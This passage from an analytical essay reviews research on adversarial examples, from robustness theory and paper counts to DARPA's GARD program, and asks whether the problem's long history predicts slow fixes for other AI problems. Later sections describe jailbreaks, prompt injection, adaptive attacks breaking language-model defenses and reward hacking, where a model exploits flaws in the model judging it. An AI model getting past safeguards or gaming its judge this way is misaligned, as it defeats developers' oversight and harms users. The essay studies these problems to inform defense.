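If U = 1, the images are pure noise, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%. In photographs, neighboring pixels mostly match, so U is enormous. Even if the only restriction on a class were that each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image stayed within half of its range, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072. The formula would then guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 18, which is far above the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

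Having many pixels doesn't by itself make images hard to classify robustly. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that this leaves the limit on robustness unchanged if the allowed perturbation grows in proportion. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels contain 3,136 numbers, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, yet CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the norm and the size of the allowed perturbation, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that this kind of geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial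 examples by itself.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this may be unavoidable, and constructed a task in which it is. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier sees two kinds of clue. With 10,000 weak clues, the task looks like this:

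- One strong clue equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest.
- Each of the 10,000 weak clues equals 0.03 · y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak clue is right only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the 0.03 signal, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every clue by 0.06 can shift the signal from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can barely change the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

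No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. Under attack, the weak clues point to the wrong label, while the strong clue usually points to the right one. The attacked example then looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong clue is wrong. Those unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must classify the other four fifths by the weak clues, and it will do the same under attack. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because the conflict between the clues is part of the task.

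Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap like this. They found that the smallest l-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220.

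If classes are that far apart, assigning each picture to the class with the nearest member gives a perfect classifier. An attacker who moves a picture by less than half the gap can't bring it closer to another class than to its own.

The proof assumes a list of every possible image in each class, but a developer has only the training images. A new picture of a dog may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to some picture of a ship than to any dog in the training set. Yang and colleagues also measured distances only between pictures in the dataset. Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked pictures looked to people like another class, so the classes as people see them do come close in places. But such pictures account for only a minority of the record network's errors.

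Yang and colleagues blamed the rest on poor generalization. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93% accurate on the training images and 44% on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.58% to 52.32%, though it did not help plain PGD training. Their explanation fits the later record better than a fixed conflict between clean and robust accuracy does, since additional training images improved both.

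### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain real clues much like the weak ones in the artificial task. They defined a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label times the feature is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that relationship by making small changes to the image. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

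The researchers tested this with a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on such images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

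The new network classified 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would then get nearly every test image wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that training on such seemingly mislabeled images gives good accuracy on normal ones.

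Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network.

These results explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task learn many of the same faint patterns. They also explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy, since adversarial training stops them from using some patterns that are useful. If the explanation is right, making ordinary training more accurate won't remove the weakness, and developers will have to discourage networks from using these patterns.

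The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about the real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate group. Removing every non-robust feature might therefore leave a classifier vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

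### Robust classifiers that take too long to find

Bubeck and colleagues thought computation was the likely obstacle. They constructed a two-class task that a linear classifier can learn quickly, but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But for a broad family of learning algorithms, the number of steps needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

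The family consists of algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, such as the average gradient. It includes gradient descent and most other common training methods. In the task, the robust clue lies in a few randomly chosen directions. The two classes are well separated along these directions, but their means, variances and many further averages match those of ordinary noise. The algorithms fail because the averages contain almost no information about which directions were chosen.

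The same paper gives a reason to doubt that data is the fundamental limit. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, the number of training examples needed to identify it grows only with the logarithm of N. With 2^3,072 candidates, the number needed would be roughly proportional to 3,072. But checking all the candidates could take too long to be practical.

Nobody has shown that the robust clues in photographs are hidden in this way. In the constructed task, the algorithms can't efficiently achieve robustness even to small changes. But gradient descent has produced networks with more than 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so photographs must be easier than the worst case.

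Training and network design can also still be improved. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) replaced ReLU with smooth functions and varied their maximum second derivative, which measures how sharply they bend. Robust accuracy was highest when this value was between 4 and 10, for two network designs and three training methods. They trained each version only once, and the result doesn't explain why networks are vulnerable, but it suggests that developers have not exhausted even simple design choices.

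### Why a robust network may have to be large

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, linked robustness to network size. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, more closely than the random noise in their labels should allow. Then its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much it can magnify a change, is at least roughly

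√(n · d / p)

A network with as many parameters as training examples can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is at least about √d, where d is the number of values in each input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so L is at least about 55. To bring L down to about 1, the network needs around 3,072 times as many parameters.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it rarely matches labels that vary at random. For any one such function, the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This rearranges to the formula above.

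The original theorem assumes isoperimetry, a condition on how the data is spread out. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker limit of √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes four more of the original assumptions, including the assumption that samples are independent.

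Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for ImageNet that they acknowledged was speculative. They assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. By this estimate, a robust network would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that small size alone might explain why ImageNet networks were not robust.

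The estimate is very uncertain. The usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet has only 1.28 million training images, which would lower the range to 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. The billion-parameter network with 71.0% robust accuracy is at the bottom of that range, but its developers also trained it on more than a billion web images, which raises n again. This makes the law hard to test. The law also gives only a minimum size, so a network can be large enough and still not be robust. It applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, which developers can avoid by stopping training early. Bubeck and Sellke note that this agrees with the success of early stopping in adversarial training.

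### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network confidently places in one class, including images that mean nothing to people. They started from random noise and changed it along the gradient until the network gave a class such as "cat" a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in.

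Their main measure is the participation ratio, which Mehouachi and Jabari applied to gradients and they apply to the variance in each direction. For CIFAR-10-sized images, where the maximum is 3,072, the ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Another measure, based on distances between neighboring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's classes had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while photographs again had about 20. For CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, the set was as large for a gibberish caption as for "a photo of a bedroom".

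Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, so every picture of a dog is close to it. In their tests of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images were farther from those sets. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions. When the researchers altered noise until it entered a class's set, it became a recognizable horse, dog or deer in a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, but in almost all other cases it still looked like noise.

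Part of this result follows from the method. The images start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the final images are still almost the same noise, so their measured dimension stays high. A high dimension therefore partly reflects how little change the network needs, and its correlation with robustness doesn't show which causes which.

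The researchers' own simplified model also casts doubt on how much a further reduction would help. For sets with few dimensions d, it puts the average squared distance from a random image at about

(3,072 − d) / 6

Cutting d from 250 to 20 raises this only from 470 to 509. An attack within the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of at most 3. The model explains well why ordinary networks are so fragile, but not why the best robust ones still fail on a quarter of the test images. Training a network to lower the dimension would be a better test, since the 18 networks had other training goals.

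### Robust networks still don't see as people do

Reznik and colleagues found little sign that the most robust networks agree best with people, as they should if robustness depends on seeing as people do. On images built to make four robust ImageNet networks disagree, the networks matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forced an average of 50%, but a network that saw as people do would still have scored above the others. When the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices, even on images built to target it.

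Unclear pictures don't explain the result, since the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the four networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The networks did better, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on images built to make other networks disagree. This means many of the failures were specific to the network under attack.

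Reznik and colleagues tested 17 further robust networks and found no clear relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people. All 17 came from the top 24 on the leaderboard, so a relation might still appear over a wider range of robust accuracy. The test also used images far outside the small budgets of adversarial training, which controls a network's answers only close to the training images. A network can therefore become more robust within the budget without learning to recognize objects as people do.

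### Does any result rule out a fix?

Human vision is the usual evidence that a robust classifier is possible. People recognize most pictures correctly, and changes that fool networks rarely affect them. Bubeck and colleagues use this to argue that a robust classifier exists, though they note that people make some errors. They cite a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and coauthors found adversarial images that fool both networks and people who see them only briefly. Human raters in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues also misidentified many adversarially altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

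Nobody has tested people as severely as they have tested networks, however, because an attacker can compute the gradient of a network but not of a person's visual system. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion that people may have hidden weaknesses, which are hard to find because an experimenter can't easily target one observer. The 90% estimate for people on attacked CIFAR-10 images is therefore an upper bound. Still, most changes that defeat even the best networks don't alter people's answers.

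Other evidence doesn't depend on people. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theorems about classifiers that already make ordinary errors, like the one for the spheres, from limits that apply to every possible classifier. Only the second kind could rule out a fix. Yang and colleagues cite two calculations of such limits for standard image datasets, and the lowest possible error under attack was zero at the usual budgets. Like the measured gaps between classes, these calculations cover only the pictures in a dataset, not every picture that could exist.

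Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of artificial tasks. In each task, the sign of one number gives the label, and a simple linear classifier can learn this rule perfectly. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it has to use the other numbers, whose relation to the label can be arbitrary. A learner would have to memorize that relation case by case, and the number of cases doubles with every added number.

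Real images are surely more regular than that, since people learn to recognize them. No known theorem rules out a large improvement in robustness on photographs at the usual perturbation sizes, or guarantees that today's training methods can achieve it.

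## 2013 to 2026: how much effort was spent and where it moved

Thousands of papers discuss adversarial examples, so a shortage of researchers is a poor explanation for why the problem has stayed unsolved. It is harder to tell how much of this work was aimed at a fix, and how badly anyone outside research needed one.

### Counting the papers

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given around 2024, he said there had been more than 9,000 papers in ten years.

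Carlini's list of papers stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university now continues it, using a program trained on Carlini's entries to select papers. By September 1, 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day.

| Date | Papers counted |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 together | over 150 |
| By November 2019 | over 1,000 |
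| Around 2024 | over 9,000 |
| September 2025 | 13,697 |
| September 2026 | about 16,500 |

The first row is Biggio and Roli's count. The rows are only roughly comparable because their selection rules differ. The Waseda program keeps any paper it scores as at least 40% likely to belong, so the list for August 2026 includes a benchmark for detecting machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The number of papers about altered images is certainly smaller than 16,500. Still, there is no sign that researchers are about to stop publishing on the subject.

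### How many papers were about defenses

The best evidence on what kinds of work were done comes from the search behind *AutoAdvExBench*. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from the past ten years and used a simple classifier to find those that might concern adversarial examples. Just over 10,000 remained, or about one in sixty. A language model then selected 1,652 of these that might describe a defense.

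Roughly one paper in six was about defenses, and that share is probably too high because the researchers told the model to include doubtful cases. The rest must include attacks, theory, surveys and applications, but the search did not separate them.

Many of the defense papers also overlap. Carlini and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences matter for training a network but not for attacking it. After removing such near-duplicates and papers without public code, they had 211 defenses left. Bunzel's catalog of four RobustBench rankings lists 186 robust networks, which gives another rough guide to the number of training methods. Work on certification and theory is harder to count.

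Researchers have broken about thirty published defenses. That is about 2% of the 1,652 candidates, and equal to 14% of the number of distinct defenses with code. Outsiders have probably never tried hard to break most of the others, so their reported robustness is unconfirmed.

In his talk, Carlini showed how little it can take to break a defense. He chose one from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference. Its classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered images, and the developers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on the images tested. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was going in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

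### A government program with numerical goals

The clearest public attempt to fund a solution came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, set out a four-year program to develop theory, general defenses and realistic tests. The call described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about defense and excluded work on defenses against single attacks.

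DARPA set goals for two measures:

success rate = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the system's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense, and B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, such as Mądry's adversarial training. For images, the success rate had to exceed 0.3 after one year, 0.7 after two and a half years and 0.95 after four. The improvement over the baseline had to exceed 1.3, then 2, then 3.

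This was ambitious, judging by results on CIFAR-10. If the baseline is an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the 2024 record of 73.71% accuracy under attack gives a success rate of 0.78, which meets the second goal but not the third. The third would require about 90% accuracy under attack, which is where Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts that progress will level off. If the baseline is instead the original Mądry network, with 44.04% accuracy under attack, the record is a 1.67-fold improvement. A threefold improvement on that network would require 132% accuracy, so that goal is impossible on CIFAR-10.

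The conversion is only a rough guide, because GARD's own tests required ImageNet-scale images along with sound or video, and included physical attacks and tampered training data. But it suggests that in 2019 a well-informed funder was asking for more progress in four years than the field has made in the seven years since.

DARPA told the teams to rely on published attacks and treated inventing new ones as out of scope, which may also have made the tests easier. A separate team could adapt the published attacks to each test scenario, but the 2020 study of 13 defenses found that a convincing test needs an attack designed for the particular defense.

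The program mostly produced tools for other researchers. Its public page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists a testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defenses, a dataset for studying adversarial patches on physical objects, and practice defenses from Google. The page gives no scores against the 2019 goals. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the program had built state-of-the-art defenses. By then DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

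The total cost is unclear. Intel, which led one team with Georgia Tech, called its share of the work a multimillion-dollar effort. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024, when the program was winding down, and nothing for 2025. At $10 million a year, the program would have cost about $40 million, or 2% of the more than $2 billion that DARPA says it has invested in its AI Next campaign since 2018.

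Contests, including the one that TRADES won in 2018, brought in more people.

### How much anyone needed a fix

For most of this period, there was little practical pressure to fix adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a realistic attacker limited to small-norm changes and found none. Carlini, who has spent years on the problem, told an audience that making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole is "not a real threat". He studied it because it pointed to something more general about machine learning.

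*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that people who attack machine learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defenses against adversarial examples a priority. In one of its cases, criminals got past a detector that recognizes phishing pages by their appearance. They used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which require no knowledge of the detector's parameters.

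People do attack classifiers outside the laboratory, and spammers were doing so before 2004. There is little evidence, though, of criminals using the small, computed perturbations that most of the papers study. This may be partly because such attacks go unnoticed, since a good adversarial example looks like an ordinary picture. But attackers also have little reason to compute perturbations when an easier method works.

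The military case for a fix is easier to make, because an enemy may have the skill and the motive to attack a classifier. Turek's example was a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. But GARD was basic research, and DARPA excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems.

Self-driving vehicles are the other obvious application. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the images from two lenses. Repeated patterns such as stripes can disrupt the comparison. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

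These were controlled tests at the university's facility, and no attacker is known to have used the method. More worryingly, Rampazzi points out that an ordinary fence can have the same effect, so this is a safety problem even if nobody attacks.

The weakness also differs from the one in image classifiers because its cause is understood and it affects conventional distance-measuring algorithms as well as AI models. Knowing the cause allowed the team to change the algorithms to recognize repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance. They also modified the AI models, and announced these defenses together with the weakness. Other researchers have not yet tested the defenses as hard as those for classifiers, though the study was due to appear at a leading security conference only in November 2026.

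### The move to language models

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers increasingly turned to language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of work, describes a shift from small changes in input data to attacks that work through the meaning of the input. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else, and the model follows them.

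The Waseda list gives a rough idea of how far the shift has gone. About nine of the 40 papers from August 2026 that the program rated at least 90% likely to belong have titles about language models or systems that combine language with vision. The program was trained on Carlini's list, so its ratings favor older topics. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and tampering with training data are much more common among the papers it rated less likely to belong.

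So the 2,806 papers of the past year don't mean that more people than ever are trying to make image classifiers robust. The shift of attention away from that problem may explain some of the slowdown in the CIFAR-10 record, but not all of it, because the slowdown began around 2020, before the shift.

### Why the newer problems may be harder

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and "unlearning" (removing knowledge from a trained model). They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defenses.

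Their argument starts with the definition of success. A computer can count an image classifier's errors, but whether a text is harmful depends on context and opinion, and judging it can require expertise. Non-experts can't easily tell, for example, whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Attacks on language models also have no equivalent of the small-norm rule. A harmful output is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so every possible input counts. An attacker who has the model's parameters can even retrain it until it stops refusing. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would be pointless, but a retrained language model can still give the attacker the information they wanted.

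Attacks on text are also harder to search for. Text consists of separate words or word fragments with nothing in between, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient. Rando and colleagues report that automatic searches over text were often little better than random and that skilled people still found stronger attacks. This hurts defenders most, because adversarial training needs a fast, strong attack.

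To score the results, researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so it gets scored as a failure. And if a developer builds the same judge into the defense to block harmful answers, the defense is guaranteed a perfect score.

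A safety test must also measure usefulness, because a model that refuses everything would be perfectly safe. But a system that people use for almost anything has no equivalent of clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a test on the same system.

In a workshop version of the paper, Rando and colleagues list three reasonable objections to their own argument. The new problems may look messier only because they are real security problems, while the old one was a toy problem. Preventing one kind of behavior in every context might be easier than getting every label right. And a system that usually stops attacks may be secure enough in practice, even without a guarantee.

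Text might also be easier to defend than images. When someone raised this after his talk, Carlini agreed that a text of perhaps a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary, offers far fewer possibilities than an image with a million continuous values. He was more worried about testing. He said he could find out within two days whether a defense for image classifiers works, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model.

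The argument about definitions seems the strongest, since better attacks or faster computers won't settle what counts as harm. It applies less to prompt injection, where a tester can specify a forbidden action, such as sending a file to a stranger, and check whether it happened. Rando and colleagues similarly recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, formal problems where progress can be measured, as the small-norm rule allowed for images.

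### How language-model defenses have fared

The early record of language-model defenses looks much like that of image-classifier defenses in 2017 and 2018. In February 2025, Rando and colleagues cited several studies in which language-model defenses turned out weaker than their developers had reported. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

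In August 2026, researchers were still publishing new defenses against both kinds of attack and breaking or auditing earlier ones, according to the Waseda University list for that month. The list also includes an attempt to bring mathematical guarantees to language models by certifying safety in conversations with several turns.

Companies have had more success using several safeguards at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic added separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But when Anthropic challenged the public to jailbreak a version of the system, four people got through all eight levels.

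In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared how long it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. They found one in every system they tested.

A company that runs its own model can keep the parameters secret, watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. White-box tests of image classifiers exclude these defenses. When they are in place, needing seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an attacker. A developer that publishes the parameters loses these defenses, because an attacker can then work in private and retrain the model.

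Official advice on prompt injection no longer assumes that a complete fix will come. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the problem may never be eliminated, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions to follow and text to read. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar flaw in database software, by keeping commands and data apart. The center advised designers to limit the damage that a successful attack can do. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

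## What the record implies about the time needed for a fix

Several researchers treat the history of adversarial examples as a warning about other AI problems. Carlini put it most directly in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He gave it in 2024, to judge by his remark that progress had flattened in the four years since AutoAttack appeared in 2020. His argument runs roughly like this:

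1. Researchers noticed the problem early, before attackers had much reason to exploit it.
2. The problem has a precise definition, and testing a proposed fix is cheap.
3. Researchers put great effort into it, with more than 9,000 papers in ten years.
4. The problem is still open.
5. So noticing an AI problem early does not ensure a timely fix.

Carlini thought his audience was worse off, with "a harder problem, and maybe less time". He advised them to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples.

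Rando and colleagues describe a similar problem. Some developers want to publish a language model's parameters in a form that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. An attacker can then choose any input, as with adversarial examples, and can also change the model itself. A company that keeps its parameters secret and closes attackers' accounts has an easier task. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a cautionary tale and suggest that aligning AI with human intentions may be even harder.

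The premises are mostly true, but the second and third need some qualification. Testing a defense takes little effort for an expert like Carlini, but the developers of many published defenses tested them incorrectly. Only about one paper in six was about defenses. Although the problem is still open, researchers have made a lot of partial progress, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to about 75%.

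The early pace of progress could have badly misled even an expert. Carlini, who had spent years breaking defenses, was fairly optimistic in 2020 because the record for robust accuracy seemed to be rising steadily. Extending that trend would have put the record near 90% by the time of his talk, but in 2024 it was 73.71%.

### One unfinished duration

Adversarial examples are only one case of how long a known AI problem can take to fix, and they are still not fixed. Counting from December 2013, the fix takes more than 13 years, but we don't know how much more.

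In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a simple rule for guessing how much longer something will last when we know only its age. It assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's life. Let u be the share of the problem's life that has already passed, so that u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If 13 years is a share u of the total, the total is 13/u years and the remaining time is 13/u − 13. That is more than t years whenever u is below 13/(13 + t), so

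probability that more than t years remain = 13 / (13 + t)

| Years from now | Chance that the problem is still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 13 | 50% |
| 50 | 21% |
| 100 | 12% |

The middle 90% of the distribution for the remaining time runs from about eight months to 247 years, and the mean is infinite. Counting from the spam filters of 2004 would raise the median from 13 years to 22. The rule therefore mainly shows that a problem's age alone is weak evidence of how much longer a fix will take.

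The rule also ignores changes in how people do research. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was 166 years old in November 2025, and the rule would have given it a 0.6% chance of being resolved within a year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved it on November 20, 2026. One such surprise would be weak evidence against a rule that allows for rare events. But Binder also reports that AI solved or helped to solve dozens of open problems within a few months. If so, the present is not a random moment in the life of an open problem, at least in mathematics.

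A more serious flaw is that the case was chosen for its difficulty. Suppose researchers noticed 100 AI problems in 2013, fixed 90 within two years and never fixed the other ten. Someone who wants a cautionary tale in 2026 will pick one of the ten. They would find a similar tale if researchers had fixed only 20 of the 100, so a case chosen this way can't show how often AI problems go unfixed for this long.

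Suppose we have no idea what share of problems people fix within 13 years, so we treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The average is then 50%. If we draw one problem at random and find it still unfixed after 13 years, the average falls to 33%. If we instead choose a problem because it is unfixed, the average stays at 50%, as long as at least one such problem was bound to exist.

The conclusion in the numbered argument holds despite this, because one counterexample is enough to show that early notice doesn't *ensure* a fix. The record can't show that early notice usually fails to produce a fix, or that a typical AI problem takes more than a decade to fix. To support either claim, someone would have to list the problems known at some past date, regardless of what happened later, and follow them all.

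### Was the standard too strict?

Carlini himself raised this objection, conceding that the standard test may have been too hard a problem to choose because the attacker knows the entire network and can change any pixel.

Part of the standard is impossible to meet because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. But when Bartoldson and colleagues left those pictures out, the record network was still much less accurate than people. Hiding the network from the attacker gives only limited protection, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

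The objection is much stronger for accidents, because random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do. If random noise were the only danger, few people would have thought the problem serious. Resistance to an adversary is enough to protect a system from chance but may not be necessary, so we can't infer much from the record about how long it takes to prevent accidental failures.

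Many AI problems fall somewhere between accident and attack, because a search for failures doesn't require a hostile person. Developers often train one model to earn a high score from another model that judges its answers. Training then favors any answer the judge scores too highly, including bad answers whose flaws the judge doesn't detect. Researchers call this reward hacking. It subjects the judge to something like a worst-case attack, even though nobody involved intends one.

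So the argument applies to fewer cases, but it still holds where something is searching for the failure, as in jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking.

### Few people needed a fix

Almost nobody was losing money to small-norm attacks on image classifiers. If people had badly needed a fix, perhaps they would have found one sooner.

Some evidence suggests that money would have helped. The largest recent gain on ImageNet came from a large increase in scale, which a well-funded company can pay for. Scaling seems to help less on CIFAR-10, so money alone would probably not have been enough there.

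Jailbreaks are a natural comparison because companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent them. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that this pressure has made jailbreaks much harder to carry out but has not removed the weakness. This is only one comparison, and jailbreaks may be harder to fix than adversarial examples in image classifiers.

If this reply is correct and demand for a fix appears only after serious harm, researchers will publish papers in the years between the warning and the harm, but companies won't work on the problem as hard as they do when a product is failing. Early warning would then help least with a problem whose first serious harm is very large.

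### Managing the risk without a fix

People use many components that they know are vulnerable. They limit what a component can do, check its output by other means and watch for misuse. The UK's cyber security agency recommends this approach to prompt injection. Carlini similarly advises alignment researchers, in effect, to choose a goal they can reach while adversarial examples remain unsolved.

Extra checks work only if they fail for different reasons. If an attack gets past each of three checks 10% of the time, it gets past all three 0.1% of the time when the failures are independent, but 10% of the time when the checks share the same blind spot. Image classifiers are much closer to the second case because they share many mistakes. A second image classifier is therefore a poor backup for the first, but a radar sensor or a person may be a good one.

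The approach also needs failures to be visible and limited in harm, so that the owner can respond before the next one. These conditions hold for a spam filter and for most uses of an image classifier, but not for a model whose parameters are already public or a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it fails. For ordinary products this is the best of the replies. It makes the wait for a fix less dangerous, though it doesn't shorten it.

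### AI that speeds up research

The last reply is that past research speeds no longer tell us much, because AI now does a growing share of the research.

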